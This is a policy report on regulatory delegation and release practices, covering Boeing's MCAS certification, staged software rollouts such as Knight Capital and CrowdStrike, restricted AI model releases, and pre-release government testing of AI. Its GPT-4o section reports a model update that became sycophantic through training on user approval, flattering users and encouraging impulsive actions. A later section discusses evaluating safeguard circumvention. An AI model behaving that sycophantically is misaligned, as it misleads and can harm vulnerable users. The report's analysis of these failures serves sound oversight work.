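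Before ODA, a company engineer who acted for the FAA dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. ODA put company managers between them, so the FAA's specialists got fewer questions. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of regulators from several countries that studied the 737 MAX, found that this arrangement also kept the engineers from raising concerns freely.

The panel counted 45 people in the FAA office that oversaw Boeing. Only 24 were engineers, and six of those were senior. Boeing had about 1,500 representatives, so each FAA engineer had more than 60 to oversee, in addition to the reviews the FAA had kept for itself. The Transportation Department's inspector general had already found in 2015 that the FAA's oversight of such companies often turned up paperwork errors rather than faults that could disable a critical system.

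### How MCAS changed

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, a control surface on the tail, to push the nose down.

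The first version of MCAS worked only at high speed, in conditions that airline pilots rarely meet, and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing let MCAS work at those speeds too and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The software could activate repeatedly, and it relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings triggered it on two flights. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

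The House committee's report and the documents it cites give this sequence:

| Date | At Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator takes more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and calls the result catastrophic | The FAA does not hear of the test, and no rule obliges Boeing to report it |
| June 2013 | Employees agree to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because a "new function" might mean more certification work and pilot training | Early briefings give the FAA this description |
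| April 2015 | Boeing continues work on the first version | The FAA decides to review the stabilizer's safety assessment itself |
| March 2016 | Managers approve the stronger version, and hours later Boeing's chief technical pilot asks to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | An official who does not know of the redesign agrees |
| November and December 2016 | Boeing submits the stabilizer's safety assessment | The FAA accepts it and delegates its final approval to Boeing |
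| January 2017 | Boeing submits a second safety assessment that covers MCAS | The FAA asks for corrections and delegates the final approval to Boeing |
| March 2017 | Boeing completes the certification work | The FAA certifies the aircraft |

Over the same period, the FAA delegated more of the project's certification tasks to Boeing, from 28 of 87 (about a third) in 2013 to 79 of 91 (87%) by November 2016.

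### Boeing's failures and the FAA's

Some of the failures would have been dangerous under any system of approval. Boeing let a single sensor trigger MCAS, software that could force the plane's nose down repeatedly. The company already knew how to reduce the risk, because it had built a safer version of MCAS for a military tanker. That version used at least two sensors, activated only once at a time and stopped if the pilot pulled back on the controls.

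Boeing's staff also noticed the problem. In December 2015, a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. In June 2016, an engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue, and a colleague replied that he didn't think so, except that a pilot might fight the software and end up with the stabilizer far out of position. This happened in both crashes. An inspector checking whether Boeing's engineers discussed hazards would have found good evidence that they did, but the discussions didn't lead Boeing to fix the design.

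Boeing did not give the FAA a full account of the new version of MCAS. It failed to submit certification documents on the changes, Aviation International News reported in *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). According to The Columbian, the FAA also never received an analysis that rated a sensor failure as potentially catastrophic but too unlikely to require a change. Boeing told the House committee that it had informed the FAA of the redesign many times, which is partly true because FAA test pilots flew the new version.

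The FAA itself failed to get this knowledge to the people who needed it. Certification engineers and the staff who approved pilot training told the inspector general that they didn't know about the revision, Courthouse News reported. The engineer who recommended letting Boeing approve the safety assessment didn't know that MCAS had become more powerful. The FAA reviewed the software in detail only after the first crash, according to Insurance Journal (2020).

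Delegation was therefore only part of the problem. When Boeing strengthened MCAS in March 2016, the FAA still planned to review the stabilizer's safety assessment itself, and it kept that task for almost nine more months. Even if it had never delegated the final approval, its engineers might have approved a system they did not properly understand. But the late handover removed one of the last chances for an FAA engineer to ask how MCAS worked. The international panel thought that technical staff who knew the details would probably have demanded a special paper on MCAS, and that it would probably have exposed the danger.

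The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded in February 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. It blamed the "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight control software, on weak guidance about adding new technology to old designs and on gaps in communication. It also found that Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the program through which the FAA delegates certification work to companies, did not make company representatives independent enough. The FAA accepted all 14 of the office's recommendations.

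The House committee was much harsher, concluding that excessive delegation had eroded the FAA's oversight and that the FAA had come to serve the company it regulated. Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the inspector general found many of the same facts, and investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee, then chaired by a Republican, reported that Boeing had improperly influenced an FAA simulator test of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure. The test took place while the FAA was deciding whether the aircraft could fly again.

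The evidence on pressure inside Boeing is more mixed. In the company's 2016 survey, 39% of the representatives who answered said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The inspector general also found signs of undue pressure at Boeing in those years, but none that related directly to the MAX. Pressure may explain why representatives kept quiet about MCAS, but they may also have thought they only had to check the design against the written rules.

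### The 2020 law and the door plug

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which includes several provisions that address what went wrong. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command, and about any later changes to that system. Before the FAA delegates work on a critical design feature, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. The FAA must also approve each new company representative, and the law forbids managers to interfere with the representatives' work.

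The disclosure duty is probably the most useful of these for software, because Boeing could no longer stay silent about a redesign just because no rule required a report. The duty still relies on the company to recognise which changes matter. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the same law reported that Boeing had reorganised its ODA unit to reduce interference, but that managers could still retaliate against representatives, for example through decisions about pay.

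In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed it for a repair and not refitted its four bolts, and Boeing could not find a record of the removal. The 2020 law did little to prevent this production failure because it had mostly strengthened the review of designs, which was where the MCAS failure had occurred.

The FAA then spent six weeks auditing production of the aircraft. Boeing failed 33 of 89 checks, The New York Times reported that March. The checks showed what workers did on the factory floor, not just what Boeing's procedures required. Later that year, the inspector general criticised the FAA for weaknesses that limited its ability to find and resolve production problems at Boeing, according to Senator Tammy Duckworth's office (*Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA's Boeing Oversight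 Failures*).

Pressure on representatives also appears to have continued. In September 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a representative to sign off a 737 MAX in time for delivery, although the representative had found that it did not meet the standards. The representative's finding suggests that the safeguard can work, but the alleged pressure came nearly three years after Congress prohibited it.

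### Taking a privilege back

Each aircraft Boeing builds needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to operate. According to AVweb's *FAA Lets Boeing Certify 737 MAX, 787 Again*, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue these certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, and had its own inspectors issue them instead.

On 29 September 2025, the FAA (2025) let Boeing resume issuing certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weeks with the FAA. In July 2026, the FAA (2026) let Boeing issue them for all aircraft of both types. According to American Machinist's *FAA Allowing Boeing to Certify 737s, 787s*, the FAA did this because over eight months it had seen comparable production quality whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates.

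Alternating weeks was a sensible test of the company because the same factory produced the aircraft in both sets of weeks. But Boeing knew which weeks were its own and had a strong reason to be careful while the trial lasted. The comparison also covered only ordinary production faults, since eight months is far too short to compare rates of rare accidents. The FAA will learn more from what it finds after the trial, when Boeing no longer has to win the privilege back.

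The FAA never withdrew Boeing's ODA as a whole, although delegated design work had contributed more to the MCAS failure than airworthiness certificates had. It renewed the authorisation in 2022 for three years instead of the five Boeing wanted, and again in 2025 for another three. It also kept more of the later design reviews for itself.

The difference is largely in the number of staff needed. CAPA's *US FAA to allow limited delegation to Boeing for airworthiness certificates* (2025) reports that the FAA limited 737 MAX production to 38 aircraft a month after the door-plug accident. At that rate, inspectors would have to certify fewer than two a day. Taking over the design work would be much harder. If each of Boeing's 1,500 representatives spent only a tenth of their time on work for the FAA, the agency would need 150 full-time specialists to replace them. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing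 had 24 engineers.

Boeing also has more than 4,800 unfilled orders for the 737 MAX. Airlines that have waited years for an aircraft can't easily switch to another maker, so halting production would hurt them as well as Boeing. A threat to stop the company completely is therefore hard to believe except after a disaster. Even after the second crash, the FAA didn't ground the aircraft until China, the EU, Canada and others had done so.

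The FAA had more success with penalties that slowed Boeing without stopping it. The limit on production reduced the company's income but still let it deliver aircraft. The FAA could also withdraw certificates for one type of aircraft and leave the company's other privileges in place. A regulator that wants a credible threat should therefore divide a privilege into parts when first granting it, and keep enough qualified people to take back any of them.

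The law also has to let the regulator act when a company fails its checks. Under US meat rules issued in 1996, the government tested plants' meat for salmonella. When Supreme Beef, a Texas meat processor, repeatedly failed, the Department of Agriculture tried to withdraw its inspectors, which would have shut the plant. The company sued, and in 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that the department could not close a plant on the salmonella results alone, though the department could still run the tests.

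### What studies of management-based regulation have found

One company's history can't show whether letting firms manage their own risks generally works. *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (Bennear 2007) tested this on state laws of the 1990s that required factories to plan how they would reduce toxic pollution. The study compared about 31,000 factories over time, both in the 14 states with such laws and elsewhere. Factories under the planning laws reduced their reported toxic releases by nearly 30% more than the others and were more likely to change their production to create less waste.

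The reductions appeared only in the first six years or so after a law passed. Perhaps companies made the cheap improvements first and ran out of them, or managers may have taken the first plan seriously and then copied it. A regulator would want to know which, because stricter inspections would help only in the second case.

The release figures were also self-reported, and a factory could stop reporting a chemical once its use fell below a threshold. Bennear later estimated that these dropped reports could account for as much as 40% of the apparent decline in Massachusetts. The planning laws probably did reduce pollution, but by less than the raw figures suggest.

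The evidence on food is less clear. In the Department of Agriculture's tests, the share of young chickens carrying salmonella fell from 20% before the 1996 rule to about 9% in 2000, then rose to about 16% in 2005. From 2006 the department tested plants with poor results more often, and it later began naming them publicly. By 2008 the share had dropped to about 7%. Plants had safety plans throughout these years, so the plans alone can't explain the rise or the second fall. The exact size of the changes is uncertain because the department did not choose the plants it tested at random, but the timing suggests that firms took more care when they expected testing and publicity.

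ISO 9001 is a voluntary international standard for quality management systems, and private auditors certify the companies that adopt it. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared adopters in California with similar non-adopters, using a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies. Adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales and employment grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Well-run companies may be more likely to seek certification, and matching can't fully correct for this. The study therefore gives a regulator more reason to expect a certified company to stay in business than to be much safer.

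Some companies formally adopt a standard but do little to follow it in practice. Christmann and Taylor (2006), in *Firm Self-Regulation through International Certifiable Standards*, surveyed 172 companies in China certified under the ISO 9000 family of standards. All had passed an audit, but they differed in how much they used the required procedures in daily work. They followed the standard more closely when customers cared about it, monitored them and could punish them for ignoring it.

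Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat hired and paid private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a trial with 473 of these factories. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

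The Gujarat result is the most relevant to ODA, because Boeing also pays the people who check its work. Changing how aircraft engineers are paid could have a smaller effect, because they may have stronger professional norms than pollution auditors and they fly on the aircraft they approve. But the experiment shows that a regulator can make checkers more honest by changing their incentives and repeating only some of their work.

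### When delegation is defensible

Aviation authorities around the world delegate approvals to companies because the companies know their products better and there is far too much work for the authorities to do alone. Boeing's engineers understand a flight-control computer better than an official who sees it a few times a year, and the FAA would find it hard to hire enough people with the same knowledge. If FAA engineers also had to check every seat bracket and cabin light, they would have less time for flight controls, and airlines would wait longer for safety improvements.

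Supporters can also point to aviation's record. US airlines had one passenger death in roughly 90 million flights between 2010 and 2018, while manufacturers did much of their own certification work. This makes it hard to argue that delegation is reckless in general. But pilots, maintenance and air traffic control also contributed to that record, and most of the aircraft were older designs whose faults engineers had had years to find. The House committee thought the good record had made both Boeing and the FAA complacent.

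Delegation is easiest to defend for changes that resemble many earlier ones, because both the company and the regulator know how such changes can fail. Examples include a new seat bracket and a routine software correction with a test that would expose any error. MCAS was different because no commercial aircraft had used such a system before. The FAA's own policy was to concentrate on new and critical features, so its engineers should have examined MCAS closely.

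A regulator also has to revisit its decision to delegate a review whenever the design changes. The FAA judged MCAS on its first description and had no reliable way of learning that the description was out of date. For software, the company could send the regulator a short notice each time it gives a system whose review was delegated more power over the product, or reduces the number of sensors that system relies on. An engineer could read the notice in minutes and decide whether to take the review back.

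The company's checkers need to be able to call the regulator without going through their managers. The regulator should repeat a random sample of their checks, as the researchers did in Gujarat, along with the checks on some of the more dangerous changes. Unions representing FAA staff warned in February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the 737 MAX, that audits after certification would probably miss unsafe features. Checking a sample before release would cost more than auditing afterwards, but it would protect passengers from the faults it found.

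Finally, the regulator has to keep practising the work it delegates. Engineers who have only read company summaries for ten years will struggle to take over a difficult review at short notice, even if the law allows them to. The FAA could keep a few ordinary reviews in every field for its own staff, including fields where companies do the job well.

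## Staged release of software and AI models

An aircraft maker has to show that a design change is safe before passengers fly on it. A software developer using staged release can also learn from the first users before the rest get the update, so nobody has to foresee every fault. But staged release protects the remaining users only if the fault appears early, somebody notices it, and the developer can undo the update.

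### How a staged release works

Developers usually release a new version to their own staff first, then to a small group of outside users, which engineers call a canary group after the birds miners once used to detect gas. The developer waits for a set time, checks how the new version is performing, and either releases it to a larger group or returns users to the previous version.

| Stage | What the developer learns | What it can still miss |
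|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Whether the version survives daily work | Faults on equipment the company doesn't own |
| Small first group | How the version behaves on customers' machines and with customers' habits | Rare faults |
| Wider groups | Rarer faults, and effects on smaller groups of users | Harm that takes months to appear |
| Everyone | Effects that need full scale, such as overloaded servers | Differences from the old version, which nobody is using any more |

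A reviewer can't get most of this evidence before release, because it depends on what thousands of people do with the product. The early stages also let the developer compare the two versions fairly, since most users still have the old one. If the developer picks the first group at random and the app crashes much more often for them than for users on the old version during the same week, the update is probably the cause.

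Before the release begins, the developer should decide what would stop it. For an app that detects irregular heartbeats, the rule might be to stop if crashes rise by a fifth, or after a single confirmed missed alarm. People who have worked on an update for months can usually find an innocent explanation for a bad result, and a written limit makes it harder to explain the result away.

The rule also has to account for repeated checks. If a team runs a 5% significance test after each of ten equal batches of data, it has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm even when the new version is no worse than the old one. A team that gets many false alarms may start to ignore them.

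### The odds of catching a fault early

Suppose that a million people use a program and that a fault strikes each of them independently with probability *p*. In a group of *n* people, the chance that the fault strikes at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A 1% stage has 10,000 people, so for a fault that strikes one user in 10,000:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The same formula gives the chance of at least one case for other faults and stages:

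| Fault strikes | 1% stage | 5% stage | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 users | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 users | 63% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 users | 10% | 39% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 users | 1% | 5% | 63% |

Widening the first group from 1% to 5% makes a large difference for a fault that affects one user in 10,000. That fault would affect about 100 people if the developer released the update to everyone at once, but about one person in a 1% stage. Neither stage is likely to reveal a fault that affects one user in a million. By the rule of three, a 95% chance of seeing at least one case would take about three million users, three times as many as the program has.

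These figures are also optimistic, because a fault can affect a user without the developer finding out. If only one affected user in ten reports the problem, the chance of hearing about the one-in-10,000 fault falls to 10% in the 1% stage and 39% in the 5% stage.

Routine crashes can also hide a new fault. If one user in 1,000 has a crash in a normal week, there will be about ten crashes among the 10,000 users in the 1% stage even if the update is sound, and anything from four to 17 would be unremarkable. One extra crash would go unnoticed unless an engineer looked into its cause. Staged release therefore works best against faults that are common, appear quickly and are easy to recognise.

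### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a mistake in installing new software cost it over $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, described the failure in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began that morning. From 27 July, its staff installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the work. That server still held old code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003.

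The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched on Power Peg. When orders with this flag arrived, seven servers handled them correctly and the eighth ran the old code. In 2005, engineers had moved the function that signaled when an order was complete and had not retested Power Peg afterward, so the server kept sending orders to the market. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades.

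Knight had installed the code in stages, but it doesn't seem to have tried it out that way. The exchange's programme did not start until 1 August, so all the servers would have started receiving the new kind of order on the same morning. Installing software gradually gives little evidence about its safety if nobody uses the new function in the meantime.

Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

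Knight then made matters worse by attempting a rollback. Its engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, but orders with the flag kept arriving and now switched on Power Peg on those servers too. A rollback is only safe if the previous version can handle what users are currently sending it. Disconnecting the system would have been better, but Knight had no guidance on when to do that.

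Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under a rule on brokers' access to markets. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to examine how it developed and installed software, limited its trading and responded to incidents. In October 2011, it had lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk used test data by mistake, and had fixed only that problem without asking whether other systems could also send faulty orders.

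The SEC also faulted Knight's annual certificate. The chief executive was supposed to certify that the company's controls complied with the rule, but in March 2012 he certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply. The wording was a drafting mistake, but the SEC held that certifying the existence of processes is not equivalent to certifying that the controls comply. A regulator using process review should keep this distinction in mind.

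The SEC's *Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity* (2014) later imposed a form of process review on exchanges, clearing agencies and some other trading venues. They must have written procedures for keeping their systems reliable, have qualified, objective people review those systems every year, and report important changes each quarter. The SEC proposed the regulation partly because of Knight's failure, but Mondaq noted that the agency chose not to extend the rules to brokers in general.

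### CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike sells security software that organisations install on their computers. On 19 July 2024, one of its updates crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled operations, and the outage disrupted emergency phone lines. At a U.S. House hearing that September, members cited an insurer's estimate of $5.4 billion in losses.

CrowdStrike already released its program code in stages. New code went to the company's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). Customers could stay one or two versions behind, and each new version also went through Microsoft's certification tests.

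But CrowdStrike sent out its threat-detection settings, which define the suspicious behaviour the program looks for, separately. The company treated these settings as data, not code. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president, told the House hearing that CrowdStrike released 10 to 12 such updates a day and that each went to all customers "in one session".

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains the failure. The settings could refer to 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. In the company's tests and its first live updates of this type, the 21st entry was a wildcard, which accepts any value, so the program never tried to read the missing item. The July update required a specific value, so the program tried to read past the end of its data. Because the program ran in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed. An automatic checker had passed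 the update because it was built on the assumption that there would be 21 pieces.

CrowdStrike relied partly on the success of four earlier updates of the same type. Four successes are very weak evidence. By the exact formula for a clean record, they rule out only failure rates above about 53%. The evidence was even weaker because none of the four updates had used the part of the program that was broken.

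A staged release would almost certainly have limited the damage from CrowdStrike's faulty update, because the fault was common, appeared quickly and was easy to notice. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1% of the 8.5 million machines that crashed, only about 85,000 would have failed. A trial on the company's own Windows computers would probably have caught the fault before the update reached any customer.

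CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it. But many that had received it crashed each time they started, before they could download the correction, so people had to repair them by hand. About ten days passed before the number of machines online returned to roughly 99% of its usual level. Recovery time should be measured until users' machines work again, as with an app on patients' phones.

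Since then, CrowdStrike has released these settings in stages too, with a waiting period after each one. It also corrected the mismatch, added checks and tests, and hired two outside firms to review its code and release process. Customers can choose to get new settings early, at the normal time, later or not at all. Meyers pointed out that customers who wait go without the latest information about threats, which is a real drawback when attackers move quickly. A wait of an hour or two would have been enough to catch the July fault, though perhaps not a subtler one.

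Representative Eric Swalwell reminded the hearing that Symantec, another security company, had already adopted gradual release of security updates after one of its updates crashed customers' computers in 2007. An auditor who looked only at how CrowdStrike released its code would have found a sensible process and missed the danger, which was in what else the company sent to customers' machines.

### Restricted releases of AI models

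AI developers often have a different reason for staging a release. They worry that some users would misuse a model even if it worked perfectly. They therefore choose first users they trust, although a random group would give better evidence about ordinary faults.

An early example was GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI published only the smallest version at first because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading text. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The stages limited the model's size more than the number of users, since anyone could download each version once it was out.

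Anthropic took a more restrictive approach in April 2026 with its Claude Mythos Preview model. Because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, Anthropic limited access to a group of companies under an initiative called Project Glasswing (InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026)). It named Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and CrowdStrike among the launch partners and gave access to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The partners were to use the model for defence, fixing flaws before attackers had anything similar.

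Anthropic relied heavily on having vetted these partners. Its automated classifiers watched for misuse but didn't block the partners' requests, according to *Project Glasswing*, an online summary of the documentation Anthropic published with the model. This makes sense for defensive work, because a security team looking for a flaw asks many of the same questions as an attacker. But the early stage therefore didn't test the safeguards that the public would later face.

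On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was expanding access to about 200 organisations in over 15 countries, each of which first had to meet its security requirements (9to5Mac (2026)). A week later it released two models. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, with safeguards meant to stop people from using it to hack infrastructure or ask about sensitive biological capabilities. Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to organisations that already had Mythos Preview (Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026)).

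OpenAI moved faster with GPT-6 Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical level of cyber capability, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI gave the model to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme. ChatGPT's paying customers and outside developers were to follow "in the coming days" (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)). Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that the early access was meant to let businesses address vulnerabilities, and compared it to Anthropic's handling of Mythos.

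OpenAI strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions before the release. It also left some of the staging to its customers. Astra was off by default for large organisations, whose administrators had to switch it on (Fast Company Middle East). According to OpenAI, administrators could limit it to approved websites and programs, require a person's approval before important actions, and expand its use gradually.

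A few days is long enough to notice an outage or a safeguard that many people can easily get around. But it is very short for fixing security flaws, because an organisation has to confirm each flaw, write and test a fix, and persuade its customers to install it. Anthropic's partners had about two months before a comparable model became generally available. The value of that head start depends on how much they repaired in that time, and a regulator could ask for figures on this.

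### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o, another model behind ChatGPT, shows how a bad update can pass through an early stage. In April 2025, an update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be dangerous for people's mental health and described the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

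The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI trains its models to produce answers that score well on a mix of reward signals. For this update, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The model then went through four kinds of check:

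- **Offline evaluations:** sets of test questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality. The results generally looked good.
- **Safety evaluations:** mostly tests of whether a malicious user could get harmful help, along with questions on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. None of the launch checks measured sycophancy specifically.
- **Expert testing:** experienced staff talked to the model. Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.
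- **An A/B test:** a small number of users tried the new model, and OpenAI compared their reactions with those of users who had the old one. They seemed to like it.

A few experts had a vague objection to an OpenAI update that had good test results. OpenAI launched it anyway, mainly because users had reacted positively, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a small staged release, and it failed because it measured the wrong thing. OpenAI judged the test partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just used to train the model. If training taught the model to win approval by flattery, a test of approval would make the flattery look like an improvement. Testing on more users wouldn't have corrected this. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), an OpenAI forum post, quotes the company's first explanation, in which it said that it had focused too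 much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

The full rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback was much easier than CrowdStrike's because the model ran on servers that OpenAI controlled.

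If OpenAI had limited the update to 5% of users over that weekend, it might have found the problem while exposing far fewer people. But it might also have received too few complaints to notice a pattern, or dismissed them as it had dismissed the experts' doubts. More time would have helped mainly if someone had been looking for evidence of problems with the update.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was hard to quantify and the A/B test results were good. It was adding tests for sycophancy, and it planned to give more weight to expert testers and, in some cases, to run an extra trial with volunteers. It had not announced this update beforehand because it expected the effect to be small, but it promised to announce even subtle updates in future and explain their known limitations.

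The promise to let qualitative doubts block a launch is the most valuable of these and the hardest for an outsider to check. A regulator could look for evidence of it in the records of later releases. If OpenAI's experts had raised similar doubts about ten later updates and the company had launched all ten on schedule, the promise would have had little effect.

### Harms that staging misses

A developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It can publish a safer version, but people can keep the old one, copy it and remove its safeguards. The developer can still release the model in stages on its own servers before publishing the weights, but the evidence from those stages has to be good enough to justify publication without the option of rollback.

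A short release stage can't reveal harm that takes longer than the stage to develop. If a chatbot makes some people emotionally dependent on it after three months of daily use, a two-week stage would not reveal this, however many people took part. The early signs might even look like success, because users would be coming back more often. A developer could keep a small group on the old version for several months and compare them with users of the new one, but this would deny that group any improvements.

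Early users may also differ from other users. Suppose a fault affects one in 200 owners of an old type of phone and no one else, and those owners make up 2% of users. The fault then affects one in 10,000 users overall, and releasing the update to a random 5% of users would catch it with a probability of about 99%. But if the first group consists of enthusiastic volunteers who all have new phones, the chance of catching it is zero. A random sample would solve this, but volunteers have agreed to take the extra risk. For a medical device, that consent is a strong reason to use volunteers, and the developer should recruit ones with different equipment and conditions.

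Vetted partners are even less representative. A bank's security team might use a model for months without trying to write ransomware, and its good conduct wouldn't show what a criminal would do. A random group wouldn't help much either if only one user in a million could cause a disaster. Having outsiders attack the model's safeguards provides better evidence about misuse than waiting for the first misuse.

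Finally, a model can do harm before anyone outside the company has access to it. Models that OpenAI was still testing were involved in a security breach at the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Gulf News' *New GPT-6 Astra model promises powerful automation with tighter safeguards*. Internal use needs its own safeguards and stopping rules when a model can break into other people's systems, even though it is supposed to be the safest stage.

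### What a regulator would need to see

A company that says it releases updates gradually might mean a month of careful comparison or a few hours between groups. Before relying on staging, a regulator should ask for:

- a list of everything the company can change on users' machines or in its service, including settings and data, and which of these changes skip the stages;
- the size of each group, how the company chooses its members and how long it waits before widening the release;
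- the harms it is looking for, how it would hear about them, and the limits that would stop the release;
- the name of someone who can stop a release without the permission of those responsible for its deadline;
- the results of a recent rollback rehearsal, including how long users waited and what happened to machines that had already failed.

The first item would have mattered most at CrowdStrike and the last at Knight. For GPT-4o, the regulator should also have asked whether the company evaluated the new version using the same metrics it had trained the model to improve.

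The regulator would then have to check what the developer did. A developer that ships 26 updates a year through four stages makes 104 decisions to widen a release or stop it. For each decision, it should record the limits, the measurements and the person who decided. An auditor can start with the decisions that somebody objected to.

A company that has never stopped a release may have excellent engineers, or its limits for stopping one may be too loose. The regulator can find out which by asking the company to deliberately put a harmless fault into a test version and checking whether the monitoring detects it.

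Staging can justify a lighter review for an update whose likely faults would appear quickly, do limited damage and be easy to reverse. A new screen layout usually meets these conditions. An infusion pump update that changes the dose does not, because the first patient to receive a wrong dose could die before anyone stops the release. Staging would reduce the number of deaths, but the regulator should still want evidence about the dose before the first patient gets the update.

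## Government testing of frontier AI models before release

Staged release is a poor way to learn about a harm so serious that even one case would be unacceptable. Some governments therefore look for evidence about frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, before release. In pre-deployment testing, a form of product-level review, a government body or other outsider examines the model.

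### What the tests look for

Testers measure what a model could help someone do and how hard it is to get around its safeguards. Those safeguards include training the model to refuse dangerous requests and adding separate filters that block them.

Testers often need a version of the model without safeguards to measure its capabilities, because a refusal hides what the model can do. Developers frequently give the US government such versions, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The results show what someone could do with the model after stealing it or defeating its safeguards.

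In a typical test of hacking skills, the model gets a simulated computer network, some tools and a target, and the testers count how often it succeeds. Suppose that it breaks in once in every 100 attempts on average. The chance that ten attempts would reveal this is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%

If a model succeeds at an attack in about 1% of attempts, testers would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, and a patient attacker could make thousands. A model may also do better with tools or instructions that the testers didn't think of. A high score therefore shows that a model can carry out an attack, but a low score is weaker evidence that it can't.

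Testers can't let anyone build a biological weapon to see whether a model helps, so they can study "uplift", which is how much better people do at a related but harmless task with the model than without it. Suppose 50 people use the model and 50 others use only a search engine. If 60% of the first group and 40% of the second complete the task, the uplift is 20 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about one point to 39. Recruiting enough people for a precise answer takes time and money. The methods are also still developing, and in November 2026 the US government's testing centre asked for public comments on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term for AI.

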